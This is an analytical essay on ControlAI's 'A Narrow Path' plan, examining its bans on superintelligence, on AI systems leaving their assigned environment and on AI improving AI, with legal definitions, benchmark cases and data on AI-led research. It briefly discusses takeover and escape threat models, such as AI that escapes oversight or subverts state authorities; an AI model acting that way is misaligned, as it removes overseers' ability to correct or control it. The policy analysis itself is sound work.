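# A Narrow Path: ControlAI's plan to license AI and to permit only bounded systems

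## What A Narrow Path proposes and why it begins with prohibitions

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans across a general range of tasks) until people know how to control it. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in October 2024. The lead author was Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, according to *The Narrow Path*, a blog post by Wood (2024) about a webinar on the plan.

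Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) wrote *A Narrow Path*, a forum post of 7 October, for policymakers. They say they made the plan because they had found no other that tried to deal with the whole problem. They assume that AI poses a risk of human extinction, and look for a response that would remove that risk for at least 20 years without one country imposing it on the others. The plan is a proposal and has no legal force.

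### Three phases and six policies

Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws and institutions that countries should set up at once, each on its own territory, to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that the national measures do not collapse when countries compete or a rogue group tries to build superintelligence. It also includes a joint international laboratory, similar to the Multinational AGI Consortium that Miotti had proposed earlier with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, and which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists among several such schemes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a human across most tasks.) In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would work out how to measure and predict intelligence, and engineers would use that knowledge to build powerful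 AI that stays under human control.

Phase 0 contains six policies:

1. a ban on developing superintelligence;
2. a ban on AI systems that can leave the computing environment their operators assigned to them;
3. a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems;
4. a rule that developers may deploy a system only with a justification of its safety, which excludes "unbounded" systems, those whose limits nobody can establish in advance;
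5. a licensing regime that caps how generally capable AI systems may become;
6. a treaty that commits countries to the same limits.

The bans on self-improvement and on leaving the environment exist largely to protect the plan's other measures. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (25 October 2024), Miotti argued that a limit on AI development does little if a system below the limit can improve itself past it or break out of the place where the limit applies. He compared the second case to a jail cell that the prisoner can open.

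Most AI systems would stay legal. Miotti told the interviewer, Gus Docker, that the 20 years would not mean stopping other AI development, and that he expected AI to transform work and education within five to ten years even without superintelligence. He gave two examples of systems whose limits a developer can already state with confidence: a network that looks for cancer in medical images, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General-purpose models, on which a handful of companies spend tens of billions of dollars, would need evidence that today's developers mostly cannot supply. The plan would therefore affect the leading companies much more than the number of systems left alone suggests.

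Docker also raised the concern that an institution able to stop everyone on Earth from building something would have more control than many people would accept. Miotti answered that states already forbid private citizens to build nuclear or biological weapons, and few people call that tyranny. He granted that the plan trades speed for safety. He also thinks that waiting makes the threat to liberty worse, because once dangerous systems are widespread, controlling them would require much more intrusive surveillance.

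### How developers train a model, and what a FLOP is

The case for starting with bans depends on how developers make large AI models, which is unlike the way engineers make most other things.

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. Developers then feed the network stretches of text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word (a "token"). A training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a large training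 run repeats it over trillions of tokens. Afterwards, developers usually train the model further on human judgements of its answers so that it responds helpfully to questions.

The first and longest stage of training aims only to reduce the model's prediction error. Some grasp of chemistry helps in predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook, and some grasp of programming helps in predicting the next line of a program, so training tends to produce parameters that supply both, without anyone listing the abilities the model should have. The developers can inspect every parameter but can't tell from them what the finished model can do, so they have to test it. A test reveals only what the tester thought to try, and Miotti said that people may still be discovering new abilities in a model a year after its evaluation. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*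 likewise says that dangerous abilities may stay hidden until a system is at work in complicated real situations. *A Narrow Path* calls such systems "found", because an optimisation procedure finds them and no human writes them.

What developers do know in advance is how much calculation they will spend. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb gives the total for a training run as

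training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens).

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into the network's prediction, and about four more go into working out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. A data centre that sustains 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would finish that training run in six million seconds, about 69 days.

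Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because it can be estimated before a model is trained and gives some indication of what the model will be able to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for halting training runs above a set size, describes total training FLOP as a key determinant of a model's capabilities. Researchers have also fitted curves, known as scaling laws, that relate the computation used to train past models to their performance.

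Docker asked why those curves are not enough. Miotti replied that they are observations, not laws derived from a theory like those in physics. People who know the curves well can say that ten times the computation will give a more powerful system, but not when it will write code as well as a given human programmer or become persuasive enough to change people's minds. The relation between computation and ability also shifts. Miotti mentioned the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which showed developers a better way to divide computation between a larger model and more training text, and brought large gains without using more FLOP. OpenAI's o1 model, new when he spoke, gained much of its ability from extra calculation while answering, which training FLOP does not include.

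### The argument for prohibitions first

Miotti and his co-authors do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it has a clear structure:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within 3 to 15 years.
2. Nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than humans, and losing control of one could mean human extinction.
3. Nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before building it.
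4. So developers should have to wait for permission to build more capable systems until there is evidence that those systems will be safe.

The time range is the loosest part. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the lower figure rests on general estimates in the field, including a blog post by OpenAI head Sam Altman that Miotti read as suggesting a little over three years. The upper figure allows for the possibility that larger models stop bringing large gains and progress has to come from better algorithms. Counted from October 2024, the range runs from late 2027 to 2039. Miotti does not think the exact date matters much, and he is right that the argument would still hold if the date were much later. The dates explain why governments should start now, but they give no reason to demand any particular kind of evidence.

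Docker asked why chatbots, which seem helpful and well behaved after training on human ratings, would not stay that way. Miotti compared the method to rewarding and punishing an animal one does not understand. It shapes behaviour during training but reveals little about what goes on inside the system or what the system will do in a setting outside its training. He added that the companies themselves do not expect the technique to work for superintelligence.

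People disagree about how likely extinction is. Miotti believes it will happen if superintelligence comes now, though he acknowledges that others are sceptical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later treaty proposal, gives around 10% as a common estimate among experts and raises the question of how governments should respond even if the risk is "only" that large.

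A Narrow Path demands evidence from developers because of its premise that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do. If engineers could calculate this exactly from a model's design and training data, a regulator could draw a line some distance below the dangerous level, like the safety margin engineers add to a bridge, and approve everything under it. This would work even if nobody could control a superintelligence. Miotti calls it the simple solution but says it is unavailable because nobody can locate the line. A developer who applies to train a larger model today cannot say on which side of the line it will fall, and neither can the regulator. The plan puts the burden of that uncertainty on the developer.

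A Narrow Path overstates its premise in one place. Its introduction says "we currently have no ability to predict the intelligence of advanced AIs" before developing them, while Miotti, in the interview, called scaling laws helpful and computation a very good proxy. Miotti's weaker claim is the defensible one, and it is enough for the argument, because a regulator needs to know whether a particular model will be able to help someone make a pathogen, and a curve of general performance does not show that.

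The case for bans requires both that AI is unpredictable and that its worst accidents could be irreversible. Docker pointed out that inventors often build first and understand later. With steam engines, for example, some failed and better ones followed. Miotti accepted that AI can develop this way and is doing so, but replied that a society can learn from an exploding factory or a crashed aeroplane because it survives, whereas an accident that reaches all of humanity leaves no second attempt. A reader who thinks the worst AI accident would resemble a plane crash therefore has no reason to accept the plan's requirement that the evidence come before the machine is built.

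### A reader's check of the introduction

A Narrow Path is about evidence, so the support for its own claims matters. Soon after publication, a reader on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI risk, graded four factual claims in the introduction on how well their footnotes supported them.

The claim that humans can create AI to rival humanity failed the reader's check. Its footnote cited a March 2023 *Scientific American* article in which a writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that the article didn't support it. The claim that superintelligence might cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars also failed, because it had no source. The reader accepted the statement that companies treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if". The reader also found the claim that leaders and scientists acknowledge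 the risk mostly supported, but noted that a report commissioned by the US State Department is far from recognition by the US government. Overall, the reader judged about half the claims accurate and called this normal for advocacy.

A second reader thought the check was too harsh on one point and too lenient on another. Missing references, in this reader's view, don't prove that the authors weren't trying to describe the world truthfully, but the "when, not if" claim should have failed too. One of the claim's two sources was a personal essay by an employee of Anthropic, another AI company, with a note that it did not represent the company, and both sources used phrases such as "could arrive". The objection to this claim is sound. The authors answered other comments in the same discussion, but it contains no reply from them to this check.

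The damage to the argument is limited because none of the four graded claims concerns control or the prediction of abilities, and removing the IQ test and the cost estimate would not change the plan's policies. But the first reader remarked that many later claims in the introduction also lacked support, which would be forgivable if the body of the plan supported them.

### Why twenty years

Docker asked why the target was 20 years and not five or fifty. Miotti called the number "a forcing function". Policy proposals tend to drift towards measures that might help somewhat, and without a stated goal, nobody can show that those measures fall short. With a 20-year target, Miotti and his co-authors had to assume every measure was in place and ask whether they really expected the result to last that long. He likened this to working through a mathematical proof.

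The plan specifies 20 years because governments move slowly. New international institutions and a new science both take a long time to build, and people who plan such projects usually underestimate how long. Miotti thought the work could take less than 20 years if everything went quickly, but reported that people with experience of building institutions were more inclined to call the figure too low. Twenty years from the plan's publication is 2044, five years beyond the late end of the authors' forecast. The measures would therefore have to hold throughout the period in which the authors expect superintelligence to become feasible, even with the better algorithms they assume in that forecast.

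A more recent proposal has a more modest aim. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay whose six authors, including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also want to delay superintelligence. Larsen spoke of spreading its development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

ControlAI's measures may not prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The announcement promises this result "with correct execution" but does not explain how the measures would achieve it. One commenter there wrote that the plan's main weakness is that monitoring large data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms. Miotti answers this kind of objection by saying that the bans and a capability test in the licensing regime would catch what a limit on computation misses. Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six policies for a research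 sprint in June 2025. According to the summary preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, he found the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound and the incentives for states to join the treaty too weak. He proposed oversight that begins with chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up, but concluded that even these additions would not guarantee the 20 years.

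## The ban on superintelligence and where its line would fall

To enforce the plan's first policy, a regulator would have to know which systems count as superintelligent. ControlAI has given several answers since 2024, and they differ enough that the same system could be legal under one and criminal under another.

### Smarter than whom

According to the introduction to A Narrow Path, AI companies hope to build a superintelligence that will "surpass the collective capabilities of all humans". The paper's policies would set a much lower limit, barring any AI from reaching a superhuman level at general tasks. Miotti referred to both levels when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute. He first described AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, added that it could often be smarter than all humans combined, and later spoke of AI smarter than any human or than most humans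 combined.

ControlAI's later documents differ in the same way. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a guide for citizens who want to lobby their governments, describes superintelligent systems as "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". But *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a 2025 brief for lawmakers, sets the rule that AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks".

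The two thresholds are far apart. A system slightly better than a good professional at most office work would break the brief's rule and still fall far short of humanity combined. Neither text settles whether copies of a model count together, though a developer can run thousands at once, and as a group they may resemble a large company more than a person. The lower threshold makes the better law because nobody could test a machine against the whole of humanity. But it means the brief would forbid systems much less extreme than the one ControlAI campaigns against. A voter who wants to ban a machine smarter than all of humanity may not want to ban one that is only better than most accountants and lawyers.

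Other proposals draw the line in different places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a high bar, at AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September 2026 according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), sets a low one. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general intelligence.

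ControlAI's recent drafts define superintelligence by the damage it could do. An amendment to a British cybersecurity bill, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, refers to systems that can, on their own, compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK parliament in September 2026, a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

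This definition no longer refers to intelligence. One advantage is that a program that proves theorems better than any mathematician would stay legal, because it doesn't threaten the police. But nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat an army. The word "circumvent" also sets a low standard, since a good hacking tool may let its user get round the police. Such tools fall outside the definition only because it also requires serious damage to national security.

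### Intent or result

The texts also differ on whether a developer's intent matters. The Direct Institutional Plan would ban "deliberate development", while under the 2025 brief a company whose model turned out too capable would be in breach whatever it had intended.

A ban based on intent can apply before anything dangerous exists, and courts already judge intent in trials for crimes such as murder and insider trading. Evidence would be easy to find at first because some companies openly name superintelligence as their goal, as Miotti told the Future of Life Institute. But they could stop saying so and keep training the same models. If developers can't predict what a training run will produce, one of them may also build superintelligence without meaning to. A ban based on results would cover that accident, but only after it had happened.

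The 2026 bill would punish both intentional work towards superintelligence and "reckless disregard" of the risk of creating it. A developer is reckless if there was a substantial risk and the developer either failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. An individual could go to prison for life, and a court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The bill also requires the government to set up a self-reporting scheme for developers who took the prescribed precautions, so that they don't hide accidents. This version fits the plan's premise better than ControlAI's others because it holds developers responsible for taking the risk even if they had no particular outcome in mind.

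### A ceiling below the line

Besides banning superintelligence, A Narrow Path sets a separate, lower limit on general intelligence, enforced through the licensing regime. Development would stop at that limit, so the plan does not depend on anyone recognising superintelligence when it appears. The gap between the limit and superintelligence has to leave room for abilities that people discover only after training, or that a model gains when people later give it new tools.

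The regulator would use computation as a first, rough limit and tests of general ability as a backstop. In ControlAI's 2025 brief, an AI Safety Board sets the thresholds and can order a model shut down. The brief is less strict than the plan because it bans outright only models that surpass humans. If a model passes the "general intelligence benchmarks" without surpassing humans, the company has to follow strict safety protocols.

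It is hard to choose how wide the gap between the ceiling and the line should be. As Miotti said, there is no measure that would show GPT-4 to be as smart as two people or ten mice, so the Board would have to use test scores. Whatever the units, the ceiling works only if the gap is wider than the largest jump between one model and the next. Otherwise a developer could train a model under the ceiling and then cross the line with its successor.

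### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because its results are so strong and so dependent on how the testers obtained them.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores from the same day. The scores differ because each used a different harness, the software that presents each game to the model and handles its replies. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is not tailored to any company's model, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation compares the lower score with other models' scores, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

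FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on it and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

A regulator could confidently say that Astra is not smarter than all of humanity combined, because nothing in these results comes close to showing that it is. Astra just as clearly falls short of the treaty paper's standard of "all cognitive tasks", since the games are a counterexample. But under that standard, a system that outperformed people at almost every job in the economy would stay legal as long as it kept one odd weakness.

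Under the 2025 brief's rule, Astra's legality depends on how the regulator combines the two tests and whom it compares Astra with, and the brief specifies neither. If the regulator averages the tests, Astra has surpassed an ordinary person, because it averages about 80% with the Standard harness, while a person with full marks on the games and zero on the mathematics would average 50%. If a system must beat people on every test, Astra has not surpassed them, because it does worse at the games. If the comparison is with a research mathematician who also plays the games well, either average could be higher.

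Switching the harness changes the answer again. The same model now scores 99.9% on the games, so its weakness there has practically disappeared. The American bill is better drafted on this point, because it covers systems that someone can "easily" modify, and changing the harness seems an easy modification. Two tests do not cover a broad range of tasks, but a regulator with several dozen results like these would struggle to explain why Astra does not at least match human performance. Neither test would help the regulator much under the British bill, which asks whether Astra could defeat the authorities.

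General ability is harder to test in an AI because its abilities do not go together the way a person's do. Someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can nearly always learn a simple game, so a few tests reveal a good deal about that person's general ability. With an AI, the verdict depends much more on which tasks the regulator chooses. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related point about chess programs. They did not reach human level on any particular day, but they had clearly passed it by the time one could crush the world champion, and noticing late did no harm in that case.

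Scores have also risen so fast that a ceiling set well above current results can be passed within months. The best result on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and Astra more than doubled that in September. A Board that set its ceiling at 50% in the spring, expecting it to last for years, would have seen it passed in about six months. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch has since corrected the test after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems in the whole FrontierMath collection, so the old and new scores are not strictly comparable. A licence condition based on the original version would have relied partly on faulty questions. Testing a model repeatedly during training would make the jumps between scores smaller, and any serious version of the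 ceiling would need to require it.

### Banning the steps instead

Miotti's general answer to vague legal lines is that definitions always leave edge cases and that courts exist to settle them. He gave it when discussing the ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. But on ControlAI's own account of superintelligence, a court ruling would come too late if it came after one had been built.

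Governments could avoid having to locate the line by forbidding the steps that lead to it. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It states that because nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, countries must also forbid activities that materially advance towards it. ControlAI's 2026 bill applies the same idea to what it calls precursors. These include computing power, whose suppliers the government would monitor, and automated AI research, which the bill would prohibit.

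The bill also lists four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it independently, meaning that any human involved is a formality or merely follows the system's directions. An evaluator could then give the old and new models the same tasks, such as breaking into a network, and check whether the new one is meaningfully better, without having to decide how intelligent either model is.

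This is a much more practical question, but it makes the ban far wider. The bill treats work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, with the same maximum penalty. For example, an AI agent might run an online shop, earn a profit and pay for its own servers while its owner only signs forms. Nobody would call that agent superintelligent, but a company that deliberately trained a model to do this better could be committing the offence. The bill also tells ministers to regulate abilities that are likely to carry over into the listed skills. Programming carries over into hacking, so almost any improvement to a general-purpose model would raise the question of whether these rules apply.

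ControlAI would require the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk, and ministers would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than the threat requires. Even with these limits, a court would seldom have to decide whether a system is superintelligent, because it could decide most cases using the list of precursors. Legislators weighing the bill should therefore spend more time on that list than on the definition of superintelligence.

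A cap on computation does not require anyone to judge a system's abilities. But Astra's two scores on the games, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same trained model, so both systems would have fallen on the same side of any limit on training computation.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* for banning AGI as well as superintelligence. He describes AGI as combining high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), each at or above the level of the most capable humans. His ban would therefore start at a lower level of capability than one that covers only systems that surpass humanity.

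Systems without all three properties could still be useful tools. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo is extremely capable, but only at the board game Go. Aguirre would also allow systems with two of the properties, but only with major efforts to manage the risk.

Astra is broad and, at least in mathematics, extremely capable, but under this definition a company could try to keep it on the permitted side by denying it tools and requiring a person to approve each action. Under the 2025 brief, which considers only intelligence, those restrictions would not affect whether Astra surpassed humans. ControlAI's 2026 bill has moved closer to Aguirre by requiring that a precursor skill be independent of human direction.

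Autonomy is also the easiest of the three to restore. Anyone with sufficient access to a model can write a program that feeds its answers back to it and carries out the actions it proposes. Aguirre therefore relies on limits on computation as well. His example limits in *Keep the Future Human* are 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for running one, which would cover the computation a model does while answering.

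## The ban on AI systems that improve AI systems

A Narrow Path proposes that no AI system may have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". This rule is meant to protect the plan's limits on computation and ability.

One of the rule's two aims is to prevent an "unmanageable and unforeseen intelligence explosion", in which an AI system that is good at AI research produces a better system, which is better still at AI research, and so on, faster than people can follow. In a 2026 preprint, Lermen traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines. The plan is meant to keep this feedback "slow and supervisable", not to end it altogether.

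The other aim is to stop a "motivated actor" from using AI to get past the plan's other limits. Suppose a law caps training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A developer could have its current model search for better training methods. If the model found one that needed only a fifth of the computation, the developer could get the results of a 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run without exceeding the cap. Human researchers also make such discoveries, including the Chinchilla scaling laws. Because the rule still allows their work, it can only slow the rate at which a cap becomes less effective.

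### What counts as a major role

Under the plan, for example, an AI may write "trivial functions", and GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, may correct typos. A language model may not train itself by optimising its own parameters.

Most actual use of AI in AI research lies somewhere between these examples. Miotti clarified the rule's scope a little when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute. He clearly wanted to prevent GPT-4 from helping considerably with the development of GPT-5, and he was equally clear that the rule would not cover an AI tool that transcribes a meeting about AI development, or Nvidia's use of AI to design chips. Docker also asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses the code to improve the company's systems. Miotti called this case interesting and said that such practices lie on a spectrum and become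 more dangerous as people delegate more to a machine they don't understand. He did not say whether the researcher would be breaking the law. He thought companies should have protocols against full recursive self-improvement and teach their staff that it is dangerous, and that courts could settle the rest.

The exemption for chip design fits badly with the aim of preventing a runaway, because better chips allow larger training runs, which produce models that can help design better chips. ControlAI may tolerate this loop because it is slow, with each new chip taking years to design and manufacture, and because computation on the new chips would still count towards any cap.

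ControlAI's later texts drop the "major role" test. According to the 2025 brief, AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", and this applies "particularly" to systems that humans did not write directly. Read literally, this would forbid even correcting a typo, and the word "particularly" means that handwritten programs are not exempt. But the brief also lists "autonomous self-improvement" among the dangerous capabilities, a much narrower category. A model that does research because a person told it to is not acting autonomously, and it may be improving a different model.

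The wording matters because the penalties are severe. The rule applies even to models too small to need a licence. ControlAI's brief for use in any country would let a regulator withdraw a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue it criminally. ControlAI's UK brief has the same rule but not that list of penalties.

### Found systems

ControlAI keeps the rule narrow mainly through the term "found system". A programmer can make a spam filter, for example, in either of two ways.

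She can write the rules herself, for example by telling the program to block any message that contains both the word "lottery" and a link. If the filter blocks a message, she can point to the line that caused it. Before running the program, she can also work out what it will do with any message she is shown.

Or she can collect 100,000 messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam. She writes a formula that gives every word a numerical weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. An optimisation program, which she also writes, adjusts the weights little by little, as gradient descent does in a language model, until spam gets high totals and ordinary mail gets low ones. This second filter is a found system, because nobody wrote the weights that determine which messages it blocks.

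A person can read through the few thousand weights of a simple spam filter and notice that "lottery" has a high one. Nobody can do that with a large language model, which is why ControlAI singles such systems out. But its definition depends on how a system was made, not on how well people understand it. Strictly, it includes the spam filter and even a straight line that a spreadsheet has fitted to house prices.

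In the interview, Miotti explained that the rule applies when one found system improves another. People may still improve found systems, and handwritten code may optimise other handwritten code. The rule must also allow handwritten code to optimise found systems, because gradient descent is a handwritten program and banning it would end all training of neural networks.

This still leaves a problem with how developers make chatbots helpful. Training on human judgements requires far more ratings than people can supply, so developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings people would give. The reward model then scores many of the chatbot's answers, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's parameters to raise the scores. A reward model is a found system, and its role in improving the chatbot is hard to call minor. The same is true of a large model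 that writes training text for a smaller one. Companies have used both techniques for years. ControlAI probably did not set out to ban reward models, which developers also use to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, but nothing in the definition exempts them.

### The October 2024 exchange

The day before ControlAI announced the plan, a critic published a short objection to this ban. The critic thought it was extreme, but found the bans on breakout (leaving the assigned environment) and on unbounded systems reasonable, and perhaps the limit on general intelligence too. The critic argued that any line between a major and a minor contribution to improving AI would probably be too strict to apply or too weak to matter.

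The critic gave the example of a hyperparameter search, which tries out different settings for a training run, such as how far each correction moves the parameters, and keeps the best. The search takes only a few lines of code, so the critic would call it a trivial function, yet it directly improves the model. The critic also noted that many programmers let an AI assistant draft a function and then edit it. They could have written the function themselves, only more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant has to save before its contribution becomes major. AI companies would have a strong incentive to stretch the definition, because research is their main business.

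The critic also questioned the rule's aims, arguing that an accidental intelligence explosion was a controversial prospect and that other measures, which the critic didn't name, would work better against malicious actors. The critic preferred a less burdensome plan built around control evaluations, which test whether a model's safeguards would hold even if the model worked against them. The critic said they held this overall view only "semi-weakly".

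When the critic repeated the objection under the announcement, ControlAI asked whether the rule still seemed too onerous given the full policy, which covers only found systems. ControlAI claimed that this limit left most harmless software alone and affected a very small subset of AI activities. The critic answered that the rule would still be fairly onerous, because nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, runs on weights found by gradient descent.

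The rejoinder is factually correct. Miotti used ChatGPT as an example of a found system in the interview later that month. But it leaves out that the rule restricts only one use of such systems. A lawyer who has ChatGPT draft a contract is not improving an AI, and neither is a programmer who uses it to build an online shop. ControlAI's claim about a small subset of activities is therefore defensible if it refers to everything people do with AI. The rule places a heavy burden on companies that build models and very little on anyone else.

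ControlAI's reply did not answer the critic's main objection. Copilot and a model that designs its own successor are both found systems, so the term cannot separate a minor role from a major one. The term also complicates the critic's example. A handwritten program that tries 100 settings in turn is not a found system, but a program that does the same job by fitting a statistical model to the earlier results to choose the next setting arguably contains one.

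The critic's claim that a vague line must be useless is less convincing. Employment law has never had an exact boundary between employees and contractors, but it still governs most workplaces because most people are plainly one or the other. A ban on AI-led research could work the same way if most of the research that worries ControlAI were plainly forbidden. In October 2024, little of it was, because AI mostly helped researchers by completing their code.

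### The laboratories of 2026

Companies have since delegated much more. In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), submitted to the US government that March, ControlAI warned that AI companies intended to give their models substantial responsibility for research once the models could handle it. After that, ControlAI said, no company or country would be in control.

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason to distrust the exact figures. People supervised the work that Claude led, but the ban in A Narrow Path depends on how large the AI's role is, not on whether a person supervises it. A system that leads a piece of research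 has a major role in it on any ordinary reading, so the ban clearly covers this practice.

The ban would also cover OpenAI's "automated research intern", at least when its research is meant to improve models. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. It announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. But a human intern who needed that much help could still have done most of the work, and several days of skilled research is far more than a trivial function.

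The best-known figure is harder to classify. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code can include phone apps and billing pages, which the rule does not cover. Even in the code for training new models, Claude may have devised a new method or only typed out a function that a researcher had already designed, and a count of lines does not distinguish the two. It is therefore arguable whether the rule bans the practice, although Anthropic would struggle to persuade a court that most of its training code consists of trivial functions.

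The ban might also cover using one model to test another for dangerous behaviour. The test doesn't improve the tested model by itself, but the developer then uses the results to correct it. A strict reading would stop safety researchers from using AI to help them, which few people who worry about extinction would want.

The rule still allows typo correction, meeting transcripts and chip design, even at a company where Claude leads a quarter of the research. It also doesn't prohibit AI from doing research in other fields, such as biology.

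The critic's dilemma is thus somewhat weaker. A regulator could also make the line more precise by using Anthropic's scale for how much of a task it delegates. A law could forbid work at the "leads" level and have independent raters apply the scale. Companies might respond by putting a person nominally in charge of every project, but the independence test for precursor skills in ControlAI's 2026 bill already disregards purely formal human involvement. Small violations would remain nearly impossible to detect, since code looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, but a laboratory that delegated a quarter of its research would leave plenty of traces in its computing logs.

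### Whether AI has sped up AI research

If AI can lead a quarter of a company's research without making progress much faster, the ban would have major drawbacks and, for now, prevent little.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch's September 2026 data insight, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Double the earlier pace would be about 28 points a year, so the index shows no sustained doubling while Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it.

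In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best AI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. But for most of that year Claude wrote at most a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so automated research is unlikely to have been the main cause of the speedup.

Some simple arithmetic explains why a large AI role need not produce a large acceleration. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, then research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

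1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI did 26% of the work instantly, the other 74% would still take its usual time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half the work, and to increase it tenfold, at least 90%.

These are upper limits, because they assume that the AI's work is as good as the work it replaces, which an independent test gives reason to doubt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very little evidence, but they suggest that writing and running the code is no longer the hardest part of research for an AI.

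The formula also shows why the steady pace so far is only mildly reassuring. The possible gain grows slowly at first and then steeply, from a factor of 2 when AI does half the work to 10 when it does nine tenths, and Anthropic's figure went from under 1% to 26% in six months. The index also lags, since a model released in September depends on research done months earlier. There is good evidence that a runaway has not already begun, but much less evidence about what would happen if AI did nearly all the research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly concludes that rapid progress towards full automation has empirical support but that its effect on the pace is less clear.

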